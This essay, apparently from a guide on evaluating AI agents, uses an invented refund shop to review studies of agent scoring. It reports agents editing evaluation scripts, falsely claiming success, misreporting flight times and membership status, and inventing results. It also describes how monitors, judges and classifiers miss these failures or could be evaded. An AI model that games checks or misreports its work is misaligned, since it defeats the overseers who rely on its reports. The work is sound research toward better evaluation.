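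Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out test scores reward hacking, which is too broad. They found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces didn't fit together. One database built this way passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. A hurried human programmer might have built something similar. The buyer gets faulty software either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. When the researchers added tests that combined features to the visible set, the gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9, because the tests now exposed what the agent had missed. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points after the same change.

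A small gap doesn't prove quality either, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so evaluators should report the held-out score itself.

### Tests that the agent cannot see

An agent can't tailor its work to a test it has never seen, but the test's designer can still overlook something. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built before SpecBench existed. The compiler had passed all of the more than 900 programs in a well-known test collection that its developers used. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all the difference came from faulty programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The well-known collection contained only valid programs, so nobody had checked whether the compiler would reject faulty ones. The invented shop would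 make the same mistake if it tested its agent only on customers who were owed money.

Some of what people want from code is also hard to test. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the model receives a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix, and the tests run on its solution afterwards. The model therefore can't score highly simply by tailoring its work to tests it was shown.

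For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project, and these four did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed.

That estimate adjusts for how strict the reviewers were. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes approved scores 50%. With this adjustment, the automatic test score was on average 24 points higher than the reviewers' score, compared with 35 points without it.

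Some of the rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, and better tests might have caught those. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which is harder for a program to judge. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise after review. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do better. An earlier METR comparison, from 2025, covered 18 tasks and one model, with METR's own staff as reviewers. Its tasks were much larger, so the two studies don't show a trend.

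### The right end state by the wrong route

A refund agent's work leaves a record that a program can inspect. Checking that record is more direct than running a test, because the record is close to what the customer wants. But it leaves out much of what happened while the agent worked.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked behind the successes on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. The benchmark decides success mainly by comparing the final database with the expected one. Three models attempted each task four times. GPT-5 then read each transcript alongside the company's policy and checked six things:

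- whether the agent's actions followed the policy
- whether it described the policy correctly
- whether it had done what it said it had done
- whether it reported data accurately
- whether it respected the customer's stated wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions

Each answer, I, is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and so is the benchmark's own verdict, U. The stricter score multiplies them, so a single violation cancels the success:

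U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅ × I₆

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes contained at least one violation, depending on the model and the domain. When these no longer counted as successes, GPT-5's success rate on the shop's tasks fell from 79% to 58%, and Mistral-Large-3's on the airline's tasks fell from 40% to 9%. On the shop's tasks, Mistral had beaten Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61%, but it lost by 16% to 27% under the stricter score.

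In one run scored as a success, the agent told a customer that his flight left at 5 pm, although its own look-up showed 11 pm. It had booked the correct flight, so the database matched the expected result. In another, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent read her record, which listed her as a regular member, but then passed her to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member. This run passed because the agent had looked her up and left the database unchanged, as the task required.

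The second case points to a general weakness in end-state checks. An agent that does nothing will pass whenever the right answer is to change nothing. This applies to every refund the shop should refuse, so clause R4 also requires a message stating the rule and the fact behind the refusal.

The 27–78% range includes more than procedural violations. Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged successes on the airline's tasks, and by their counts, about 50 breached the policy-compliance criterion. The others involved only misstatements, unkept promises or ignored wishes. They confirmed 94% to 95% of the flags for each model. But they read only flagged cases in this exercise, so it doesn't measure how many violations GPT-5 missed.

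An end-state check can also reject good work. In one airline task, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow her to cancel. The agent correctly refused and offered to book her a new flight. She agreed, and the agent passed only because the simulation ended before the agent could make the booking. The check required the database to stay unchanged, so it would have failed the agent for a booking that the policy allowed and the customer wanted.

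The shop's owner therefore has to choose how much the program compares. If it compares only the refund in question, it will miss a second refund that the agent sent elsewhere, but if it compares the entire database, it will penalise the agent for correcting a customer's address. The owner could have it check every payment the agent made during the session and any other fields the contract protects, and ignore the rest.

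### Confirmation from somebody else

The strongest evidence comes from someone who did not do the work but can see its result. For a refund, this could be the payment provider, the bank or the customer, though none of them sees everything. The provider knows how much money it sent but not how much the shop owed, so the program still has to compare the payment with the order and the returns policy. The customer knows whether the money arrived but may think she was owed more.

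When a person provides the evidence, the timing and wording of the question matter. A customer's thanks on the day are no evidence that the money moved, but a week later she could check her statement and answer "Did £40 reach your card?"

Independent people also disagree with one another. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted. Independent people's time is also expensive, so the shop can ask the customer question only for a random sample.

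### Writing a rule over tool calls

Some violations that an end-state check misses are clearly visible in the order of the agent's tool calls. Clause R6 requires the agent to confirm who is asking before it pays. A program can enforce this if somebody writes the rule precisely.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, do this with temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens before, after or until something else. One of their examples is a rule that a refund may come only after a policy check. Adapted to the shop's identity check, it reads:

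(¬refund U identity) ∨ G ¬refund

At each step of the session, "refund" is true if the agent calls the refund tool, and "identity" is true if the identity check returns a match. The sign ¬ means "not", U means "until", ∨ means "or" and G means "at every step". The left half is true if an identity check succeeds at some point and no refund happens before then. By itself, it would reject a session in which the agent rightly refused a refund without checking identity, so the right half accepts any session without a refund.

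Small differences in wording change what the rule prevents. If "identity" meant only that the agent had called the checking tool, the agent could issue a refund even after a failed check. The formula also doesn't tie the check to a particular customer, so an agent that handled two customers in one session could confirm the first customer's identity and then refund the second. To prevent this, the shop could start a new session for each request, or add a rule that the account receiving the refund must match the account that passed the check.

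Software turns the formula into a small state machine. Suppose the agent reads an order and immediately proposes a refund. The machine starts in a state that forbids refunds, and reading an order doesn't change that. The refund would break the rule permanently, because a later identity check couldn't undo the violation. The monitor therefore blocks the call before the payment tool runs and returns an error that names the missing step. When an identity check succeeds, the machine moves to a state that allows refunds, and the agent's next attempt goes through. The same machine can also replay the log of a finished session to check whether the agent broke the rule, and it gives the same result each time.

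Some rules require something to happen later, such as "Every refund is followed by a message to the customer." The monitor can't record a violation of such a rule until the session ends, because the agent might still send the message. Before then, the monitor can remind the agent to send it.

Xiao and colleagues tested their system, ContrAgent, on a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven fields, including banking and health care. The procedures permit some requests but not others. Each setup used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

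| Setup | Permitted requests completed | Forbidden requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The agent receives no procedure | 91% | 32% |
| The prompt contains the procedure | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| A monitor enforces rules over tool calls | 90% | 98% |

Both the prompt and the second model made the agent refuse many requests it should have completed. The monitor avoided this and added about 0.14 seconds to a typical task. With a weaker version of Gemini, the prompt's blocking rate fell to 45%. The monitor's rate stayed at 98% because its decisions don't depend on how well the agent follows instructions.

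These results come from favourable conditions, because the benchmark's procedures are explicit enough to translate into formulas. A real returns policy may contain vague phrases such as "in reasonable condition". ContrAgent also grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers work. When the researchers replayed 5,435 recorded sessions in which agents had broken a procedure, the rules caught about 75%. In most of the rest, no rule covered the violation. A tool-call monitor also cannot judge what the agent tells people in free text, so it would not have caught the 5 pm flight.

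### Which steps to prescribe

An owner who prescribes the order of every step, usually by requiring the agent to match one good sequence of tool calls, can reject acceptable work. Suppose the agent must read the order, read the policy and confirm the customer's identity before it pays. It can do those three things in six different orders, all of them acceptable, but strict matching would reject five. It would also reject an agent that read the order a second time to make sure.

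The identity rule accepts all six orders because it specifies only what must come before a payment. The owner can enforce a step this way if getting it wrong would cause harm that is hidden or hard to undo, the same test she uses for her strictest limits. That test covers getting a customer's consent before charging the card, but not the order in which the agent reads documents, because a mistake there will show up as a wrong amount.

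Xiao and colleagues' results on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, show how much one unimportant rule can distort a score. They wrote 37 rules from the benchmark's policies and counted a task as reliably done only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts without breaking any of them. Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the field, but scored 0% in every field once rule violations counted. In nearly all its successful sessions, it had broken a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, its scores in the three fields rose to 59%, 26% and 19%.

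The policies did contain the rule, so counting the violations was correct. But a manager who saw only the 0% could not have known whether an agent had a habit of breaking a formatting rule or had paid strangers. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their own score also treats every violation as equally serious, and they suggest weighting violations by risk. The shop can count an otherwise successful task as failed if it involves an identity failure, and list lesser breaches separately.

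A rule is also less likely to reject good work if it requires a condition instead of a particular tool. The condition "identity confirmed" can be met when a customer logs in, enters a code sent to her phone or speaks to a member of staff. If the rule requires the phone-code tool, the agent has to send a code even to someone who has just logged in.

### Keeping the scoring code out of reach

All of these checks are reliable only if the agent can't change the program that runs them. In machine-learning work it often can, because the script that measures a model's accuracy is in the same folder as the code the agent is supposed to improve.

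Atinafu and Cohen studied this arrangement in *RewardHackingAgents* (March 2026). They gave agents three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging whether a sentence is positive. Agents could raise their scores dishonestly by changing the scoring code or by using the test data during training. They compared four setups. The first had no protections, the second calculated the score with a clean copy of the code kept outside the agent's workspace, the third blocked access to the test data during training, and the fourth combined both protections.

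The first tests used scripted attacks that tried both methods. Without protections, both methods worked every time. Each protection on its own stopped the method it was designed for but left the other fully effective. The two protections together stopped both methods in all 120 runs for each of the two language models.

In a later experiment, agents were told to improve the score but were not told to cheat. They tried to alter the evaluation in about half the runs and never tried to read the test data. When the official score came from the clean copy, their changes no longer affected it. The protection made a typical run 25% to 31% longer.

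The 50% rate is a poor guide to current agents. The two language models were small and old, and one had about a billion parameters. The rate also combines results from two agent designs, which may have behaved very differently. Any edit to the scoring script counted as an attempt, so some attempts may have been accidental. Separation is still worthwhile whatever the exact rate, because a clean copy also protects the score from accidental edits.

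For the shop, separation means that the checking program runs under its own account, which the agent can't use, and reads the payment provider's records directly. The program should calculate the amount owed from the order and the returns policy, because if it relies on the agent's calculation, it will repeat the agent's mistakes. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the order or policy records. If it can edit the returns policy, for example, it can make a wrong refund pass the check without changing the program.

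## Rubrics and graders for work that a program cannot check

In the invented shop, a program can check whether £40 went back to the right card, but not whether a refusal was clear to the customer or whether a written report would help the owner run the business. Those judgements need a rubric and a grader to apply it, and a language model is the cheapest grader available. Models match experts fairly well on narrow questions about a text they are given, but they have done much worse at judging whether an agent finished its job.

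### From a judgement to a list of criteria

Suppose the owner also asks her agent for a monthly report on why customers return goods, to learn which refunds the shop could have avoided. Her first rubric has three lines: the report is thorough, its findings are well supported, and its recommendations are useful. Two careful people could disagree about any of these without either being wrong, and a long report would probably pass all three. She can improve each line by asking what she would look at to decide whether the report meets it.

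| Weak line | Usable line | Link to the objective |
|---|---|---|
| The report is thorough | It gives the commonest reason for refunds on each of the five most-refunded products | She can't fix a problem with a product that the report skips |
| The findings are well supported | The three requests cited for each reason do give that reason | A wrong reason leads to a useless fix |
| The recommendations are useful | Each recommendation is a change that the shop itself can make | She can't redesign a supplier's shoes |

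Each new line makes one claim that a grader can settle by looking. If she can't fill in the third column for a line, she should delete the line.

If a rubric line contains several claims, the grader may check only some of them. This seems to have happened in the brief on electric-car charging described earlier, a worked example in *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026). One line required a charging company's profit or loss from its most recent annual or quarterly report, cited to the regulator's website and not to a press release. The grader rejected two drafts for citing the wrong kind of document, then passed a third that gave the company's loss for 2024. The run took place in May 2026, and American public companies report every quarter, so newer reports should have existed. The grader's explanation included the year but not whether a newer report existed. If "most recent" had been a separate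 line, the grader would have had to give a verdict on it.

The rubric also needs negative criteria, which take points away. Otherwise an agent can collect points by including everything the rubric might reward, true or not. For example, the owner could deduct points if the report presents an estimate as a count.

According to Nowicki and Bhat, a grader's default failure is to approve everything. A grader told to check that the brief covers demand charges (fees for peak electricity use) can stop once it finds a paragraph about them, whereas one told to find a figure in dollars per kilowatt or a share of operating cost has to produce it. They also recommend naming the shortcuts a writer might take and listing what the grader should ignore, such as style. The rubric should define what counts as proof without prescribing a command, because if the command isn't available, the check may silently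 fail to run.

They suggest that people without a rubric give the model a good example of the finished work and ask it to turn the example's strengths into criteria. They say this reliably works better than writing criteria from scratch, but they give no measurements. The owner should still edit the result, because the model may turn accidental features of the example, such as its length or a chart on the first page, into criteria.

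### Hard minimums

Weights tell the grader how much each line counts. The next table scores one invented report, with a pass mark of 70.

| Criterion | Points available | Points scored |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the commonest reason for each of the five products | 25 | 25 |
| The cited requests give the stated reason | 25 | 0 |
| Each recommendation is a change the shop can make | 20 | 20 |
| States how many of the month's requests the agent read | 20 | 20 |
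| Fits on two pages | 10 | 10 |
| Presents an estimate as a count | −15 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 |

The report passes, but its main finding is wrong. It attributes refunds for a pair of boots to their size, but the customers it cites had complained about late delivery, so the owner would rewrite the size guide needlessly.

A hard minimum prevents this. The owner can decide that a report fails if its citations don't support its reasons, however well it scores elsewhere. The same report then goes back to the agent despite its 75 points.

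With a pass mark of 70 out of 100, giving the line more weight would let it fail a report on its own only if it were worth more than 30 points, and at most three lines can be worth that much. Hard minimums also have a drawback, because a single mistake by the grader can reject a good report. She should keep them for faults that would make the report useless or harmful, and use weights to compare reports that are already acceptable.

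PhysicianBench is a medical test for agents, with 100 cases in which an agent retrieves patient records, takes actions and documents them. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), a run succeeds only if it passes both the program's checks on the records and a rubric on reasoning and documentation, so a well-written note can't make up for a missing prescription. The shop could score refusals the same way, with a program confirming that the policy contains the cited rule and a grader judging whether the message explains it.

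### Rubrics written by physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is a large-scale example of grading with expert rubrics. It contains 5,000 conversations about health and was built with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some conversations were synthetic and others came from people trying to make models fail. The model being tested writes the next reply in a conversation, and a grader scores that reply against a rubric that physicians wrote for that conversation.

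There are 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. Each is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, according to TechRound. The score is the points earned divided by the points available. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, because a good answer about chest pain has little in common with one about a routine check-up. Another 34, called consensus criteria, apply across many conversations, including one about referring emergencies to urgent care.

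Penalties make up a large part of the rubrics that *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. Of the 41,180 criteria, 12,218 (about 30%) described something that a good answer should avoid.

OpenAI still works with a network of physicians. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, noting where an answer misses context or sounds too confident, and that this feedback becomes criteria. The shop's owner could likewise read ten old reports and write down what annoyed her before she drafts any criteria.

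### How well the model grader matched the physicians

HealthBench's grader is GPT-4.1, which decides whether a response meets one criterion at a time. To test it, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one consensus criterion. The measure of agreement is based on the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For the verdict "not met", P is the share of the grader's "not met" verdicts that the physicians also gave, and R is the share of the physicians' "not met" verdicts that the grader also gave. The same calculation for "met" gives a second score, and the average of the two is called macro F1. The physicians' verdicts were "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of them. Its macro F1 would be only 0.435, because its score for "not met" would be zero.

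*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the test on 3,000 cases and got 0.707. These scores are far from perfect, but physicians agreed with each other about as well as the model agreed with them. On OpenAI's measure, both kinds of agreement ranged from 55% to 75%.

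Borgohain and Mariathas examined why the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in the physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Real medical uncertainty had no such effect. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying it would help but wouldn't make the physicians unanimous.

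This suggests that the shop should calibrate its people first. The owner and Priya could separately mark the same 20 old reports, line by line. A model can't agree with both of them where they differ, so they should resolve each difference, checking whether they had enough information before they rewrite the line. They can then compare the model's verdicts with their own on reports they did not use to adjust its instructions. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, reports such a comparison on 82,500 held-out decisions. Its model grader scored a macro F1 of 0.844 against one group of physicians and 0.808 against another. A grader can have a good overall score and still have a high false accept rate, so the owner will need that rate too.

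Agreement on the criteria doesn't show that a high score makes patients healthier. HealthBench grades a written answer, and no patient acts on it.

### What the health scores now show

*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that average scores on the original benchmark roughly doubled within a year, but worst-case performance was still about a third lower. It also reports that models remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context. This is another reason for hard minimums, since a patient with chest pain gets a single answer, which may be worse than average.

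In April 2026, OpenAI introduced HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations between models and clinicians. About a third came from physicians looking for weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI deliberately included a larger share of hard conversations than clinicians would normally produce. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports the launch scores. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 without it, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

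OpenAI built the benchmark and ran its own models on it, so an independent group needs to repeat the comparison. The physicians' low score may mean that they wrote worse answers, or that the rubrics reward coverage that a chatbot provides and a busy doctor leaves out. The benchmark partly addresses the second possibility by adjusting scores for length, because longer answers can influence automated graders.

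In June, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, which it offers to free users, performed about as well as its best models on a combination of health tests that included this one. A separate panel of physicians also compared answers and rated the model's above those written by other physicians. This gives the rubric scores some support because the panel judged whole answers, but OpenAI ran this study too.

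### Graders that mistake confidence for completion

Advani tested whether model graders could detect false success in 9,876 trajectories from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for a simulated airline, shop and telecoms company. The trajectories came from eight model families.

The benchmark's check of the final state marked 1,730 trajectories as failures. Advani sorted these by the wording of the agent's last message, counting phrases such as "has been processed" as false success and phrases such as "I cannot" as honest failure. There were 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. A person checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5%. False successes made up 36% of failures and about 6% of all sessions. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length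 before acting. Its reasoning often contained arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

The rate also depended heavily on the setting. False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could verify the state independently. Agents may make fewer false claims when somebody else can check, but Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because there was one such setting, it had 15 false successes, and it differed from the others in other ways.

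A second set of 1,879 trajectories came from AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for payments, email and music. These agents write "success" or "fail" into a database when they stop, so nobody has to interpret a message. All 1,879 attempts failed, but the agents reported "success" in 75.8% of them. This figure covers only the two agent designs that ever reported failure, and the models were older ones such as GPT-4o, so it is weak evidence of the rate today.

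For the main test, Advani asked five models to judge whether the customer-service agents had completed their tasks. The result is an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false success receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. A perfect judge scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. At 0.64, the judge would rank about 36 of every 100 pairs the wrong way round.

| What the judge received | Best AUROC of any judge |
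|---|---|
| The whole session | 0.576 |
| The session without the closing message | 0.640 |
| The session and a five-point checklist | 0.576 |
| Only user requests, tool calls and tool results | 0.605 |
| The session and an instruction to go through it turn by turn | 0.590 |
| The session and the full task specification | 0.632 |

All the results in this table come from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last row is the most surprising, because the judge did only a little better than chance even though it had a specification listing the actions the agent should have taken.

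Confident wording explains part of this. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated sessions with completion phrases as 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than sessions in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of the real outcome. They showed the same preference when only failed sessions were compared. When Advani paired a false success with an honest failure, the judges found the false success more suspicious in only 18% to 30% of pairs. Rewarding agents based on such verdicts would encourage them to make more false claims.

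Advani also reports that judges scored no higher than 0.54 on AppWorld, apparently because they took a long series of actions as a sign of completion. This is weaker evidence, because the judges had to tell false claims from honest ones, which anyone could do by reading the status field. Every attempt in the set had failed, so a perfect judge of completion would have given them all the same verdict and scored 0.5.

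### Simple classifiers and their limits

Advani then trained much simpler programs to recognise false success. The simplest counts words and pairs of words in the closing message and learns how much weight to give each. It reached an AUROC of 0.85 on customer-service tasks left out of its training. A version that uses decision trees and a separate small neural network each reached about 0.83. The tree-based program takes about a thousandth of a second per session, while a model judge takes about four seconds.

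Advani overstates their practical value. When each method flags the most suspicious 10% of sessions, the tree-based program reportedly catches 72% of false successes and the best judge 13%. But the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the program's test sessions and about 45% of the judge's. If 45% of sessions are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags only 10% of sessions can catch no more than 22% of them. The AUROC comparison avoids this problem because AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, and the simple programs still score clearly higher on it.

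These programs have other limits. Half of the sessions that the tree-based program flagged at the 10% level were false alarms. Scores fell to 0.69 or below when a program trained on airline sessions was used on shop sessions, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new field raised the word-counting version's score to between 0.79 and 0.83. Training on sessions from 2024 and testing on newer ones gave a score of 0.73, so the telltale wording changes as models change. An agent trained to avoid detection could presumably learn to change its wording faster.

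The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But none of them could open the database, and a better model would still lack that evidence if it saw only the transcripts. The shop's checking program can compare payments directly, so the owner doesn't need a judge or a classifier for that part. Where no such record exists, a classifier would be useful for choosing which sessions a person should read first.

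### Graders that decide when an agent may stop

Some products now let a model grader decide when the work is done, so if the grader is too lenient, the user gets unfinished work. Anthropic's Outcomes, the loop that produced the charging brief, uses a separate grader with the same model and tools as the writer. The grader opened every web page the brief cited and searched for each quotation. The first draft met five of the seven requirements for coverage, the second met six, and the grader passed the third after about 13 minutes.

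Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) claims that Outcomes raised task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with gains of 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for slides. These are internal results, and Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks or how it judged success. If a similar model judged success, some of the gain may come from agents learning what such a model accepts.

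The goal command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a lighter grader. The user types a condition, such as that all tests in a folder pass. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation after each turn and returns one of three verdicts: not yet met, met or impossible. If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent gets the reason and keeps working. The small model can't run commands or open files, so it bases its verdict only on what has appeared in the conversation.

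OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a command with the same name, but according to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the working model itself marks the goal complete after comparing it with evidence such as test results.

| | Outcomes | Goal command in Claude Code | Goals in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the work is done | A fresh copy of the working model | A smaller model | The working model |
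| What the decision rests on | The finished file and the rubric | The condition and the conversation | The session and its evidence |
| Can the decider look for itself? | Yes | No | Yes |

Grading in a separate context removes mistakes that come from having done the work. A writer who slightly misremembers a quotation is unlikely to check the source again, and a writer who took a shortcut has already justified it. A fresh grader doesn't share that memory or justification. Outcomes also requires a verdict on every criterion, which makes dull criteria harder to skip.

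A grader with a fresh context can still miss mistakes. If it is a copy of the model that wrote the work, it may share that model's misunderstandings, for example about which accounting figure counts as a net loss. No grader can be relied on to enforce a requirement that is missing from the rubric, and a fresh context does not help a grader detect a false source that looks genuine.

The goal command removes less, because its evaluator reads the agent's own account. The evaluator is in much the same position as Advani's judges, although a test result printed in the conversation is better evidence than a polite closing message. Anthropic therefore advises users to write conditions that the agent's output can demonstrate, with one measurable end state, a stated way to prove it and any limits. For example, a user could require the test command to finish without errors and forbid changes to other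 test files. If a script can check the condition, users can have Claude Code run that script each time the agent tries to stop.

Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that such loops suit work whose completion can be verified, like repairing broken tests. He thought having a person decide was far more important for work that needs design judgement.

### Research that experts rejected

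*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work that a program cannot check. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing time for experiments. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

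The agents completed all the engineering. They repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments, and produced finished papers with code to reproduce the results. Their work would have scored high on a rubric that listed these parts, but the experts gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a certain kind of change in data and, when they failed, concluded that no such method would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

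The agents already had a critic much like the grader in Outcomes. It was a fresh model that saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form, and over fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the experts later identified, including hand-picked examples, but it listed them among many minor complaints and mostly rated the papers weak rejects. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

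The experts added a sense of which fault mattered most. They had spent months on the same questions, so they could see that the choice of data ruined the paper and that careful wording could not fix it. Some of that knowledge can go into a rubric afterwards, for instance as a hard requirement that conclusions not rest only on hand-picked examples, but someone had to read the papers first to know that the requirement was needed.

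The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the lead agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught every case before the final draft. The agents had to write a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative findings. The study also can't show whether the AI critic could recognise good research, since a critic that rejected everything would have been right both times.

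Reviews like these take experts days, so few organisations can review every piece of work this way. The shop's owner could read one returns report a month herself before looking at the grader's marks. If she finds a serious fault that the grader missed, she can add a line for it to the rubric.

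## Scoring work that is honestly reported as unfinished

Clause R9 of the shop's contract lets the agent hand a difficult request to the staff, but the scoring has to allow this too. If a handover counts as a failure, training on that score will favour agents that claim success instead. A short calculation shows how much credit an honest report of failure needs, and how much would make the agent stop trying.

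### When a false claim pays

A finished request earns 1 point, and an honest report of failure earns h. A false claim of success earns 1 if nobody detects it and −k if somebody does. If the chance of detection is d, a false claim earns on average

(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−k) = 1 − d(1 + k)

Honesty pays better when h is greater than this, which means

d > (1 − h) / (1 + k)

| Credit for honest failure (h) | Penalty for a false claim (k) | Honesty pays better when detection is |
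|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never |
| 0.3 | 0 | Above 70% |
| 0.3 | 1 | Above 35% |

The invented shop's original dashboard matches the first row. An open ticket added nothing to the resolution rate and a false "resolved" carried no penalty, so even if every false one had been caught, the agent would have had no incentive to leave the ticket open instead.

Under the new contract, a program compares every refund with the payment record, so d is close to 1 for missing refunds. d is much lower for refusals that give a false reason, because only Priya's weekly sample of 30 out of about 230 requests (13%) would expose them. Even if she spots every false reason in her sample, k would have to be about 4.4 for honesty to score better on average at h = 0.3.

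A heavy penalty is risky when the checker makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags truthful reports of success as false at a rate f, those reports earn 1 − f(1 + k) on average. An agent that has finished the work scores better by saying so only if f is below the same threshold, (1 − h)/(1 + k), so the threshold must lie between f and d. Advani's model judges often rated honest failures as more suspicious than false successes, and with a grader like that, there may be no value between f and d for the threshold to take.

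### When giving up pays

Trying also has a cost, c, in tokens or time. An agent that reports failure at once earns h. If it tries, succeeds with probability p and otherwise reports the failure honestly, it earns p + (1 − p)h − c. Trying is better only when

p > c / (1 − h)

With c = 0.1 and h = 0.3, the agent should try any request that it has more than about a 14% chance of completing. Raising h to 0.8 raises that threshold to 50%, so the agent would hand over even work that it had almost a 50% chance of finishing.

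This makes a penalty for false claims more attractive than extra credit for honest failure. Setting h = 0.65 and k = 0 gives the same 35% detection threshold as h = 0.3 and k = 1, but raises the giving-up threshold from 14% to 29%. The owner should improve detection first, then consider a penalty. She should set h at roughly the value of a good handover to her, so 0.3 is reasonable if the agent's notes save the staff about 30% of the work on a request.

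She could also award h only after the agent has made a real attempt. But if an immediate handover earned nothing, then with these figures the agent would attempt even hopeless requests, because the 0.3 it earned for failing would exceed the 0.1 it spent trying. Some immediate handovers should therefore earn h, for example when a customer asks for a person.

### Paying for "I don't know"

A benchmark that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else sets both h and k to zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such scoring helps explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. A model that guesses will sometimes earn a point it would have missed by saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave some, but possibly less than for a passable answer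 containing errors.

Penalizing wrong answers more than declined ones can reverse a ranking. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Accuracy alone puts o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

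Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If p is the chance of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 (misprinted as 2 in the 2025 version) and 9 for t = 0.9. Giving t points for "I don't know" and no penalty for errors creates the same incentive. The same reasoning applies to an agent that is unsure whether it has finished. If its work is certain to be checked, h is 0.3 and k is 1, the agent should claim success only when it is more than 65% sure.

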